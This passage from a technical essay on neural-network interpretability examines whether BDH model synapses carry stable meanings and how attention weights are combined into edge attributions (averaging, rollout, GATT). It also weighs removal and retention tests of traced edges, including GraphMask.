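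They also interpret the synapses in terms of logic. If each neuron stands for a fact, a strong synapse from $i$ to $j$ resembles the rule "if $i$, then $j$", and an active $i$ lends support to $j$. They treat the synapse's strength as a bias on how likely the system is to consider that implication next, not as a truth value.

Pathway's later statements are bolder. Its *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) describes synapses as encoding "semantic concepts, not tokens" and calls the statistical result for one synapse proof of interpretability. The company's overview of the design contrasts interpretability that "emerges from the architecture itself" with explanations produced afterwards. Pathway also expects that monitoring synapses might let people diagnose unexpected behaviour and intervene when a model starts to go wrong.

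This case is partly right, because the update rules are exact and local, and anyone with the model can check them. But as with attention weights, an exact rule doesn't establish what a synapse means or whether it affected an answer.

### How sparse the activity is

According to the paper, about 5 per cent of neurons are typically active. In a separate test, Kosowski and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 65,536 neurons on a repeating pattern of letters consisting of a fixed 13-letter opening followed by a random eight-letter word repeated eight times. In the second layer, between 4.0 and 7.5 per cent of neurons were active while the word was new, and about 2.5 per cent were active while it was repeating and the next letter was predictable.

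Even if only 5 per cent of the 49,152 neurons at each end are active, one token strengthens about 6 million synapses in each layer. Nobody can read a list that long, so any explanation built on synapses depends on how someone chose the few to show.

### The currency synapse

The best evidence about meaning comes from a model with about 38 million parameters, which Kosowski and colleagues trained on European Parliament proceedings in English paired with Spanish, Portuguese and French. They searched for synapses whose strength distinguished sentences containing a concept from sentences without it. They found a few, including one that strengthened at currency names and another at country names. The currency synapse strengthened at both "British Pound" and "livre sterling", which suggests that it responds to meaning rather than spelling.

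A search through billions of candidates will turn up some good matches by luck. Kosowski and colleagues therefore tested the currency synapse on sentences generated with ChatGPT, 50 about European currencies and 50 about European politics with no mention of currencies. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups, gave U = 2,368 out of a possible 2,500, with p < 10⁻¹⁴. If one pairs every currency sentence with every political one, the currency sentence has the higher value in about 95 per cent of pairs. (The paper also reports a rank-biserial correlation of 0.86, which would mean 93 per cent. The printed U implies 0.89, so one of the figures is slightly off, but the difference hardly matters.)

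This is good evidence that the synapse tends to be stronger after text about currencies, but weaker evidence that it is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one concept. A synapse for money or trade in general might have passed the same test, depending on what the political sentences mentioned. A stricter test would include sentences about prices, budgets and banks that name no currency. For the country synapse, the paper gives highlighted examples but no statistical test. It also doesn't estimate what share of synapses have a recognisable meaning, so we can't tell whether these are typical.

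### What an active synapse shows

Suppose the text about Thorildsplan adds that a coffee in the park costs 40 kronor. The currency synapse would presumably strengthen. If the model then answered "Sweden", it might have used the mention of kronor, or it might have relied on the sentence about Stockholm without using the synapse. The synapse would look the same in both cases just after the word "kronor". Since it also responds to yen, dollars and pounds, it couldn't have identified Sweden without other synapses.

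A strong synapse shows that its two neurons were active in turn earlier in the text. If the synapse is as selective as the currency synapse seems to be, its strength is a fairly reliable sign that the concept came up. But a strong synapse doesn't show that one neuron activated the other, since Kosowski and colleagues say that a synapse strengthens "even if there was no direct causality between the two" activations. They note that allowing synapses only where a fixed connection already exists would make synapse strength a more causal record, but the models they trained have no such restriction.

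A stored synapse can influence the answer only if its sending neuron is active again when the model produces the answer. What the synapse retrieves must also survive the inhibition and the cut-off at zero, and it can only reach neurons that are already active. The product $\sigma_{km} x_m$ at the token where the model answers is a better measure of use than the strength $\sigma_{km}$, because even a strong synapse contributes nothing when its sending neuron is inactive. This product is the counterpart of message size in an attention model.

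A synapse's strength also sums contributions from every earlier token. After a sentence about yen and dollars, the strength is a single number that combines the two contributions, and only a log of the activity at each token can separate them. Tracking the strength token by token, as the paper's highlighted examples do, gives more information than its final value.

Removing a synapse and checking whether the answer changes would be a more direct test (a later section covers such tests). Kosowski and colleagues report no such experiment, and none seems to have appeared since. Pathway's August 2026 account mentions intervention only as something users may be able to do. *BDH-CQ* (2026), the follow-up paper from the same month, lists contributions on performance and behaviour but no test on synapses. The experiment looks feasible even in the tensor form because, apart from the effect of normalisation,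 removing one synapse means subtracting a single vector of 256 numbers from the memory.

### The connectivity graph and its threshold

The best-known picture of BDH shows a network of 8,192 neurons and 46,820 edges with a dense core and a sparse periphery. It shows the fixed weights $G^x$, which are the same whatever text the model is processing, so it can't explain a particular answer.

The picture also shows only part of a model. Pathway's caption gives the model 8,192 neurons, but according to the paper it has 32,768 in four equal groups, and the picture covers connections within one group. Connections within and between the groups form 16 blocks of weights. Kosowski and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points, and in each, 12 of the 16 blocks had the expected distribution, with a long tail of large positive weights. They picked one block from one model as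 representative. The four blocks that didn't fit seemed to carry mainly inhibition, and the paper leaves them out of its analysis.

The number of edges depends on a threshold. The picture keeps only weights of 1.2 or more, which are 0.07 per cent of the block's about 67 million weights. Kosowski and colleagues chose 1.2 because the tail of large weights begins to stand out from random noise there. Their hypothesis, which is a sensible basis for a threshold, is that compressing the weights into thin matrices adds noise to all of them, so only the largest are likely to reflect what the model learned.

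Some findings hold at other thresholds. The network's modularity, which measures how far it divides into clusters with more links inside than between them, peaked at a threshold of about 1.0. It stayed almost constant until the graph had well over a million edges, while the modularity of comparable random networks fell quickly to zero, so the clustering seems to be real. The edge count and apparent sparseness depend much more on the threshold, because the same weights could also give a graph with more than 20 times as many edges.

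The model doesn't apply this threshold when it runs. The picture has about six incoming edges per neuron. If 5 per cent of neurons are active and the activity is spread evenly, an average of 0.3 of those six edges come from active neurons. The model, however, adds up weights from about 410 active neurons in the group. Most of these weights are small and many may cancel out, but nobody has shown that the model would give the same answers without them. Someone tracing a path through the picture could easily miss most of what reached each neuron.

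Kosowski and colleagues drew a similar graph of the synapse strengths in one layer. This graph does depend on the text. They removed the negative values, which come from how the model encodes position, and then applied what they call a small positive threshold. Anyone presenting such a graph as a trace should give the threshold, the share of the total strength it removes, and at least one version of the graph with a different threshold.

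### Independent work so far

Other people have trained BDH models, but mostly to see whether they work. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes a 25.3-million-parameter model trained on 100 million bytes of Polish text to check that the official design could be trained and could generate Polish. It reached a validation loss of 1.41. A commenter on the BDH paper's Hugging Face page adapted the design to images and reported 79.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Neither experiment tested whether synapses have stable meanings, and no one seems to have published an independent repeat of the currency test.

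Another commenter there found the interpretability intriguing but less impressive because autoencoders, separate networks trained on a model's activity, already seem to recover concepts from ordinary language models. This is a fair objection to treating concept-specific synapses as unique to BDH. BDH could still make a second network unnecessary if its synapses are as selective and as complete as the concepts an autoencoder finds, but nobody appears to have compared them. The Polish model's checkpoint has an open licence, so researchers could use it to look for a currency synapse in another language and test what happens when they remove it.

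## Combining weights across heads and layers into one score per edge

In a model that uses attention, an edge has one weight for every head in every layer. With five layers and eight heads, that makes 40 weights per edge, but a drawing of the graph usually has one line for each edge. The single score that combines an edge's weights is called an edge attribution. The rule for combining them can change which edges look important, even when the weights stay the same.

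### Averaging over heads and layers

The simplest rule is to take the mean. If $\alpha_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$ is the weight of the edge from node $j$ to node $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, then for $H$ heads and $L$ layers the score is

$$\bar{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}.$$

A mean over heads can hide an edge that only one head weights heavily. If one head in eight gives an edge a weight of 0.9 and the other seven give it 0.01, its mean is about 0.12, so it ranks below an edge that has 0.15 in every head. Taking the maximum instead ranks the first edge well above the second, at 0.9 against 0.15. Neither rule measures whether the specialised head affected the answer.

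AttentionExplainer, a tool in the widely used graph network library PyTorch Geometric, by default takes the maximum weight over heads and then over layers (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.attention_explainer*). Each edge's score is therefore its highest weight anywhere in the model, which tends to favour edges into nodes with few neighbours.

The mean and the maximum also ignore where an edge leads, so an edge has the same score whichever node's output is being explained. When explaining a single node, the tool drops edges too far away to reach that node but doesn't adjust the scores of the rest.

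### A two-layer example

Suppose we want to explain the output at a target node t, which receives messages from a and b. Node a receives messages from c, and b from d. The model has two layers and one head, with the same attention weights in both layers. The edge c→a has weight 0.3, d→b has 0.9, a→t has 0.7 and b→t has 0.1. The remaining attention at each of these receiving nodes goes to the node itself, which is 0.2 for t, 0.7 for a and 0.1 for b.

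With averaging, d→b scores 0.9 and c→a scores 0.3. But information from d can reach the target only through b, and the edge from b to the target has a weight of just 0.1. Multiplying the weights along each path gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the path from c and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the path from d, which reverses the ranking.

The layer in which a message arrives also matters. A message from c that reaches a in the second layer cannot go on to the target, because there is no third layer to carry it. The mean still counts that message as much as the one in the first layer.

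### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, made path products a standard tool for reading attention in language models. Their method, attention rollout, begins by averaging the heads in each layer into one matrix, $W$. To account for the residual connection, they mix in the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

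$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I.$$

They then multiply these matrices from the last layer back to the first. Each entry of the product is a sum over all the paths from one input token to one output position, with the weights multiplied along each path. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out the two-layer case, which has one path for each possible token in the middle.

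In the example, rollout gives c a score of 0.35 × 0.15 ≈ 0.053 and d a score of 0.05 × 0.45 ≈ 0.023, again the reverse of the order from averaging. However, these scores are for starting nodes rather than edges. If c could also reach the target through b, its score would combine both routes, and we couldn't tell from it which edges had carried the information.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer Transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an unknown-word marker, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these effects with the attention scores over 2,000 sentences. The average rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout up to the last layer and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, but the first layer's raw attention reached 0.69. On a sentiment task with DistilBERT,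 a compact version of BERT, rollout's correlation with input gradients, another measure of importance, was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

They warned that the method rests on many simplifying assumptions, including the equal split between attention and the residual connection. For a head that attends mostly to an attention sink, a residual share of 0.5 is far too low. They also expected rollout to favour early tokens in models that generate text. In such a model the first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there.

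Later work on larger models supports this. In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) computed rollouts for Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B and found that nearly all the weight went to a few unimportant tokens, in much the same pattern for different texts. They explain this by counting paths. At each layer, information can go through the attention step or bypass it along the residual connection, so a model with $N$ layers has $2^N$ paths. A 28-layer model has about 268 million, of which 91 per cent include between 10 and 18 attention steps and only 28 include exactly one. Rollout therefore mostly reflects very long paths, and Liang and colleagues suspect that many of these do no useful work.

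They then split the rollout by number of attention steps and trained an image classifier to recognise which text each attention map came from. On maps from Qwen2-1.5B, a model left out of its training, the classifier identified the right text 27.9 per cent of the time with full rollouts and 76.5 per cent with paths of exactly three attention steps. The classifier doesn't test whether the maps are faithful, but maps that look alike for every text can't explain much about any one answer.

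The sameness also has a mathematical cause. In a two-token example, the first token gives 0.9 of its attention to itself and the second gives 0.2 to the first. After mixing in the residual connection, the first token has a weight of 0.95 on itself and the second has 0.10 on the first, a gap of 0.85. Each further layer with the same weights multiplies the gap by 0.85. After 20 layers, the first token's share is about 0.68 in its own rollout and 0.64 in the second token's, so the attribution hardly depends on which token is being explained. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, analyse this contraction in general and measure it in Transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar data, where it got stronger with depth. They point out that it comes from multiplying such matrices and is not by itself a sign that the model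 has learned anything.

On a question-answering task, rollout did little better than chance at finding the answer. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, gave Llama 3.1-8B 350 questions whose answers appeared word for word in an accompanying passage, and measured how highly each method ranked the answer's tokens. Rollout scored 0.147, compared with 0.113 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. AttnLRP, which works backwards from the output through the whole network, scored 0.565.

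Lan and colleagues' own method scored 0.601. It takes the strongest head in each layer and, for each input token, multiplies the direct weights between that token and the output position across the layers. This suits a dense model, where every input token has a direct link to the output. It wouldn't suit the two-layer example, because c has no direct edge to the target and would get the lowest possible score.

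### GATT: a path product for each edge

Shin, Li and colleagues adapted the path idea to score edges. They first described their method, GATT, in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Interpretations of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024), and later in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2025). GATT starts from the computation tree, a diagram with the target at the top, then the nodes that send to it in the last layer, then the nodes that send to those in the layer before, and so on. An edge can appear in the tree many times. GATT multiplies the edge's weight at each appearance by the weights of the later steps that lead up to the target, then adds up the products.

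In matrix form, let $A(m)$ be the attention matrix of layer $m$, averaged over heads, with one row for each receiving node. The score of the edge from $j$ to $i$ for target $v$ is

$$\phi^{v}_{j \to i} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} [C(m)]_{vi}\,[A(m)]_{ij},$$

$$C(m) = A(L)\,A(L-1) \cdots A(m+1), \qquad C(L) = I.$$

The discount $[C(m)]_{vi}$ is the total weight of all paths that lead from node $i$ at layer $m$ to the target by the final layer. If there is no such path, the discount is zero and the edge's use at that layer doesn't count.

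For c→a in the example, the second-layer term is zero because a message that reaches a in the second layer can't go on to the target. The first-layer term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The edge a→t appears in both layers. It counts in full in the second, and its first-layer message is multiplied by 0.2, the target's attention weight on itself, so the score is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. The table compares GATT with the mean and with a sum over the same appearances without the discount.

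| Edge | Mean over layers | Sum without discount | GATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a→t | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| b→t | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| c→a | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| d→b | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The scores add up to the number of layers, which is two here, if links from nodes to themselves are included, so they are not probabilities. This total is useful for checking an implementation. It also means that scores from models of different depths aren't directly comparable.

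The original graph attention network keeps a node's own information through the node's link to itself, and has no separate residual connection unless one is added. Most language models have a residual connection, so anyone applying GATT to them has to decide what share to give that connection. Rollout's equal split would lower a→t to 0.56 and c→a to about 0.053. The score for a→t would then be nearly 11 times the score for c→a, up from 4 times, even though the attention weights are the same.

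### The test on Cora

Shin and colleagues tested GATT on Cora, a standard set of machine-learning papers linked by citations, where the model predicts each paper's topic. They masked one edge at a time by setting its attention score to zero before the softmax, and measured how much the output changed. For a two-layer graph attention network (GAT), these changes had a correlation of 0.85 with the attributions from GATT and 0.18 with those from averaging.

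This is strong evidence that averaging is a poor rule for GAT, but weaker evidence for the discount, since the sum without the discount already reached 0.77. In the two-layer example, the undiscounted sum still ranks d→b above c→a, but it moves a→t to the top because that edge appears more than once in the tree. Much of GATT's advantage on Cora may therefore come from counting how often an edge appears in the paths to the target, which favours edges close to the target.

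The masking also leaves the edge with some weight, because the softmax turns a score of zero into e⁰ = 1 before rescaling. If a node's two incoming edges have scores of 2 and 1, setting the first score to zero only lowers its weight from 0.73 to 0.27. If an edge's score was negative, masking raises its weight. Deleting the edge would require a score of minus infinity. The correlation of 0.85 therefore measures how well GATT predicts the effect of setting a score to zero, which could differ from the effect of deleting the edge.

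GATT averages the heads first. This has a drawback, since Shin and colleagues found that its faithfulness often fell when the model had eight heads. Multiplying averaged matrices treats each head's output as equally available to every head in the next layer. Abnar and Zuidema chose this assumption deliberately because later steps mix the heads' outputs, but a trained head may rely mainly on the output of one particular earlier head.

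### Why the result for GATv2 is so much lower

Shin and colleagues ran the same test on Cora with GATv2, a revised version of the graph attention network. The correlation was 0.10 for GATT and 0.01 for averaging. GATT was still good at picking out the edges whose masking changed the predicted topic. Its AUROC was 0.96, which means that it ranks a randomly chosen edge of this kind above a randomly chosen other edge about 96 per cent of the time.

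Both results can be true because the correlation measures how closely the size of the score follows the size of the change across all edges, while the AUROC measures only whether the edges that changed the prediction rank above the rest. A method could rank those edges well and still get the sizes badly wrong. The AUROC may also be a fairly easy test if most of those edges lead directly into the target, since GATT tends to rank such edges highly.

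The low correlation might come from a difference between the two models. *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2021) showed that GAT's attention is "static", meaning it ranks possible senders in the same order for every receiving node. GATv2 switches the order of two operations so that the ranking can depend on the receiver. In GAT, the last step in computing a score shrinks negative values, usually to a fifth of their size. GATv2 applies that step earlier, so its final scores can be strongly negative.

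This could matter greatly when the test sets scores to zero. Suppose a node in GATv2 has two incoming edges with scores of −1 and −5, which give weights of about 0.98 and 0.02. Setting the second score to zero raises that edge's weight to 0.73. The output may change a lot because the edge now has a large weight, even though the model had hardly used it and GATT would rightly have given it a low score. GAT would shrink the same two values to −0.2 and −1, so the same masking would only raise the second weight from 0.31 to 0.55. Some of the gap may therefore come from a fault in the test rather than in GATT. Repeating the experiment by deleting edges instead of zeroing their scores would help settle this.

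Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are highly explainable once the weights are combined properly. Their evidence supports this for GAT on this task. For GATv2, it supports only the narrower claim that GATT can find edges likely to change the prediction. An edge that scores 0.4 does not necessarily have twice the influence of one that scores 0.2. The rank correlations for SuperGAT, another GAT variant, were weak or negative.

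The weaker results are also more relevant to language models, because most of these models use dot-product attention, where the order of the senders depends on the receiver's query, as it does in GATv2. There is no good reason to expect the figure of 0.85 from GAT to apply to them.

Besides the combining rule, training also seems to matter. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) compared explanations of models that coordinate groups of agents. Plain attention scores were the most faithful when training had pushed each agent to concentrate its attention on a few others. Otherwise, GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges, did best. A simple rule is less likely to score edges wrongly when nearly all of a node's weight falls on one of them.

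### Tests where the right edges are known

Shin and colleagues also used artificial graphs, where the correct explanation is known from how the labels were made. In BA-Shapes, house-shaped groups of five nodes are attached to a large random network, and the model classifies nodes by their position in a house. The correct explanation is the edges of the house. In Infection, some nodes are infected and each node's label is its distance from the nearest infected one, so the correct explanation is the path the infection would have travelled.

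GATT matched the known edges much better than averaging did on both datasets. Infection is more informative for tracing reasoning because a good score requires finding a connected route to the target, like the one from Thorildsplan through Stockholm to Sweden. Averaging cannot favor edges that connect to each other.

But these datasets only specify which edges determine the label. A trained model might predict the label another way, for example by recognising the top of a house from how many neighbours a node has. An accurate trace of that model would score lower for leaving out edges the model never needed. High agreement with the specified edges is therefore stronger evidence of an accurate trace when the model is nearly always right and has no easy shortcut.

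### What the combined scores leave out

All these rules start from attention weights, so they leave out the size and content of the messages. In the two-layer example, d would overtake c by 0.27 to 0.21 if d's vector were three times as long and nothing else changed it on the way. One could multiply matrices of message sizes instead of weights. Liang and colleagues describe several methods that use message length or how far each message moves the result. These methods need more of the logged data, but they deal with the most obvious error.

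Path products don't account for the nonlinear steps between layers. They assume that whatever arrives at a node is passed on, scaled by its share but otherwise unchanged. However, a graph attention network applies an activation function after each layer, and a Transformer layer contains a multi-layer perceptron. Either could erase the message from c before a sends anything to the target. Biccari and colleagues note that rollout omits the value and output projections, normalisation and the perceptrons, so they treat it as a diagnostic of attention, not an explanation of the prediction.

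*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) shows that in a purely linear graph network, the output's sensitivity to an edge gives the exact effect of removing that edge from one layer. But with even a simple activation function, removing an edge may switch neurons on or off in ways that are hard to predict. Lu, Mills and colleagues account for this in Graph Output Attribution, a 2024 method that expands the network's output into a sum of terms containing the edges, the node features and the pattern of active neurons.

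An edge's averaged weight also stays high when the messages from its different heads cancel out. Whole heads can have opposing effects in models that process images and text together. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* reports that removing the most important head left others unopposed and pushed the model away from its original behaviour, and that removing more heads partly restored it.

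Those experiments, from *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads* (2026), removed whole heads rather than single edges, so they don't show how often an individual edge's messages cancel.

Attention-based edge scores are never negative, and they don't depend on which answer they are used to explain. If a language model scores "Sweden" and "Denmark" from the same final vector, GATT gives each edge the same attribution for both answers. An edge that made "Sweden" less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

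Adding up an edge's use over layers gives misleading scores even in the row of four nodes from Thorildsplan to Sweden. Suppose the model has three layers. The Stockholm node in document 1 splits its attention equally between its two neighbours, and the Stockholm node in document 2 gives 0.73 to the one in document 1 and 0.27 to Sweden. Leaving out residual connections, GATT gives the three links towards Sweden scores of about 0.37, 0.73 and 1.27, in order from the park. The chain needs all three links, so the rising scores reflect closeness to the target, not importance. The last link's score also includes 0.27 for a message that left Stockholm in the first layer, went to Sweden, back to Stockholm and then to Sweden again, and so contains nothing about the park. Keeping each layer's terms separate would make this visible.

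All of GATT's tests used node classification on graphs, without a language model. A language model has many more layers, so the discount for an early edge would be an entry in a long product of attention matrices. That product could contract as it does in rollout, giving early edges nearly the same scores whatever the target.

In the Graph Machine, the product would also have to include the seven dense layers, since most paths through the model pass through at least one of them. Leaving them out would give a score of zero to an edge whose message reached the answer through a dense layer, and would credit the remaining paths as if they were the only ones. If they are included, GATT also scores millions of dense links, so a drawing that shows only the stored pointers should state their share of the total score.

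## Testing whether the traced edges change the answer

An edge attribution predicts that the high-scoring edges matter to the answer and the others don't. The direct way to check this is to change the edges and run the model again. A removal test takes out the top-ranked edges to see whether the answer changes, while a retention test keeps only those edges to see whether it stays the same. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) treats removal as a test of whether the edges are necessary and retention as a test of whether they are sufficient, and requires a good explanation to pass both.

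Researchers call both kinds of score "fidelity", but their labels for the two conflict. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) uses "Fid+" for removal and "Fid−" for retention, whereas *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) does the reverse. It is safer to say in words which edges stayed in the graph.

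### Why both tests need random edges

Suppose we ask a model whether a graph has more black edges than blue ones. The graph has 5 black edges, 3 blue ones and 10 of other colours, and the model answers correctly by counting. A perfect trace lists the eight black and blue edges. Removing them leaves zero edges of each of those colours, so the answer changes to no. If we instead keep only the traced edges, there are still 5 black and 3 blue, so the answer is still yes.

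Random edges can also pass these tests. Removing eight random edges would change the answer about 34 per cent of the time, and keeping only eight random edges would preserve it about 61 per cent of the time. Passing either test once is therefore weak evidence, and the result needs to be compared with the results for many random sets of the same size.

The random edges should also be able to affect the answer. In a model with several layers, many edges are too far from the answer to affect it, so almost any trace would affect the answer more than a random sample from the whole graph. A stricter control samples only edges that can reach the answer, with the same number from each layer as in the trace.

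### Two ways to remove an edge

Di Mauro and colleagues point out that "removing an edge" can mean deleting it from the graph, so that the model recomputes everything that depends on the graph, or leaving the graph alone and setting the edge's message to zero. In the row of four nodes from Thorildsplan to Sweden, suppose again that the Stockholm node in document 2 gives a weight of 0.73 to the other Stockholm node and 0.27 to Sweden. Removing the edge between the two Stockholm nodes in either way removes the information about the park. If the edge is deleted, Sweden's weight also rises to 1, because the softmax has only one neighbour left, and Sweden's message becomes almost four times as large. If the edge's message is set to zero instead, Sweden's weight stays at 0.27.

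The two removal methods give the same result if each layer adds up its messages and no message's weight depends on which other edges exist. Attention breaks the second condition. Di Mauro and colleagues tested how much this matters using integrated gradients, which scores an edge by turning it on gradually and adding up the output's response. They ranked the edges once with each removal method, then tested both rankings under both methods on 11 combinations of dataset and model. In nine, each ranking did better under the method used to build it. Graph-based language models use the same softmax that causes this difference, but the size of the effect in these models is unknown, because all the tasks involved classifying whole graphs and only three combinations used attention.

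The results also depended on whether a link counted as one edge or two. When Di Mauro and colleagues treated the two directions of a link as a single unit, the pattern appeared in all 11 combinations instead of nine. Each link in the park example stands for two directed edges, so anyone testing them has to specify whether they remove one or both.

Silencing the message is usually the better test of a trace, because a trace is a claim about messages. Deleting the edge tests what the model would have done without that link in its graph. GATT's masking test set an edge's score to zero before the softmax, which neither silences the message nor deletes the edge. In the Graph Machine, silencing means setting a pointer's final weight to zero without rescaling the others. Erasing the stored pointer is a much larger change, because later layers build new pointers from it by referral.

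### When removal takes the model outside its training

Either method can create conditions that did not occur in training. In the row of four nodes, Sweden has only one incoming edge, and deleting it leaves the softmax with no inputs. The retention test usually departs further from training conditions because it removes most of the graph.

In an example from *GInX-Eval* (2023), researchers kept only the explanatory parts of toxic molecules, and the model's internal vectors for these fragments were more like its vectors for non-toxic molecules. If the answer changes in such a case, we can't tell whether the missing edges held the evidence or whether the model failed because the graph was unlike its training data. GInX-Eval addresses this by retraining the model on the reduced graphs, but it then tests a different model from the one that produced the trace.

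*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a milder test that removes only a random share of the edges being tested, which keeps the graph closer to the training data. The effects will generally be smaller, so the test needs to be repeated with new random draws.

Silencing messages creates a separate problem because it shrinks them. If a mask halves messages that carry 40 per cent of a layer's total squared length, that total falls by 30 per cent. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, masked graphs using the known correct edges, so a bad choice of edges could not have distorted their results. The model's vectors still shifted away from their usual range, and the gap in message size grew from layer to layer. They suggest replacing each message with a random vector of the same length, which removes its content without shrinking it.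 This may not solve the whole problem, because random directions may also be unlike those the model usually processes.

Another option is to learn the replacement, as Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov did in GraphMask, a method they designed for language models with a graph component. A node that loses a message receives a replacement that is the same for every edge in that layer. The node still gets its usual number of messages, but the replacement contains no information about the sender.

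### GraphMask step by step

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, start from a trained model and leave its parameters unchanged. They run it once on an example and record every node's vector and every message. A small neural network $g$ then computes a gate for each edge in each layer:

$$z_{u,v}^{(k)} = g\big(h_u^{(k-1)}, h_v^{(k-1)}, m_{u,v}^{(k)}\big).$$

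Here $m_{u,v}^{(k)}$ is the message from node $u$ to node $v$ in layer $k$, and the two $h$ vectors belong to its sender and receiver. The gate decides between the message and the learned stand-in $b^{(k)}$, which the paper calls a baseline:

$$\tilde m_{u,v}^{(k)} = z_{u,v}^{(k)}\, m_{u,v}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{u,v}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}.$$

A gate of 1 keeps the message and a gate of 0 replaces it. Each layer has its own gates, so GraphMask can keep an edge in one layer and drop it in another, as tracing a multi-layer model requires.

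The model then runs again with the gated messages. Replacements in one layer change the node vectors from which the next layer computes its messages, so the final output reflects all the replacements together. If this output matches the original, Schlichtkrull and colleagues call the replaced messages superfluous.

Training has to keep as few edges as possible without changing the output much. For each example, the objective is

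$$\max_{\lambda}\, \min_{g,\,b}\; \big(\text{number of kept edges}\big) + \lambda\,(D - \beta),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs and $\beta$ is the difference allowed. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows while $D$ is above $\beta$, which makes preserving the output more important, and shrinks when $D$ is below it. A tolerance of 0.03 worked well for all the tasks.

A yes-or-no gate has no useful gradient, so gradient descent can't train it directly. During training, GraphMask instead draws each gate's value at random from a distribution that can produce exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between, and adjusts the probabilities. By the end of training, nearly all the gates had expected values close to 0 or 1.

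The network $g$ is trained once over many examples and then applied to new ones, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues call amortisation. Its input includes only what is available at the layer in question, not the model's final answer. Both restrictions are meant to prevent hindsight bias.

### Hindsight bias

In the graph with 5 black, 3 blue and 10 other edges, a single black edge is enough to preserve the answer "more black", since 1 is greater than 0. A search for the smallest set that preserves the answer will return only that edge, which passes the retention test even though the model counted eight edges. When the correct answer is "not more black", the search can drop every edge, because a tie at zero gives the same answer. In both cases the search uses the answer, which the model had not yet computed while it was processing the edges.

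The removal test shows that the single edge doesn't decide the answer on its own, because removing it leaves 4 against 3 and doesn't change the answer. But a search for the smallest set of edges whose removal changes the answer has a similar fault, because it stops at two black edges, whose removal is enough to produce a tie.

A shared gating function can't easily take this shortcut. In this task, all black edges have the same sender vector, receiver vector and message, so $g$ has to give them all the same score, and dropping them all would make the count wrong.

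Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested this on star graphs, in which 6 to 12 outer nodes each send one coloured edge to a centre. A one-layer model learned to compare the number of edges in two named colours without error, so the researchers knew which edges it needed. In the table, precision is the percentage of kept edges that the model needed, recall is the percentage of needed edges that the method kept, and F1 combines the two.

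| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search (smallest set that preserves the answer) | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, trained on each example separately | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, trained over the dataset | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The difference between the two versions of GraphMask is good evidence for amortisation, because both use gates and the same kind of penalty. Integrated gradients also did well, but it needs a cut-off between high and low scores. The researchers chose this cut-off using examples where the right edges were known, and no single value suited graphs of every size. For a real language model, the right edges aren't known, so the cut-off can't be chosen this way.

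The task also suits GraphMask unusually well because edges of the same colour are interchangeable. In a deep model, node vectors in the later layers may already contain most of the answer, and a gating function could learn to use it. Amortisation is therefore probably less effective against hindsight bias near the output than near the input.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) formalizes a related weakness. It calls a subgraph that merely lets the model reproduce its prediction a trivial explanation, and notes that one prediction can have many such explanations. A retention test alone gives no reason to prefer one over another.

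### What GraphMask found in a question-answering model

Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied GraphMask to De Cao and colleagues' WikiHop model, using a version that starts from simpler word vectors than ELMo's. GraphMask kept 27 per cent of the edges, and accuracy fell only from 59.0 to 58.6 per cent. Dropping a random quarter of the kept edges lowered accuracy to 55.2 per cent, so they weren't just unneeded edges that GraphMask had failed to remove. Training with five random seeds gave fairly similar choices of edges (an agreement score of 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

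The methods disagreed sharply about which layers mattered. The first three rows below show how each method divided its kept edges or total score among the model's three layers. The last row shows accuracy after dropping all the edges in one layer.

| | Bottom layer | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMask (%) | 51.6 | 28.8 | 19.6 |
| Integrated gradients (%) | 11.3 | 33.0 | 55.7 |
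| GNNExplainer (%) | 4.3 | 11.9 | 83.8 |
| Accuracy without that layer's edges (%) | 33.1 | 41.6 | 52.0 |

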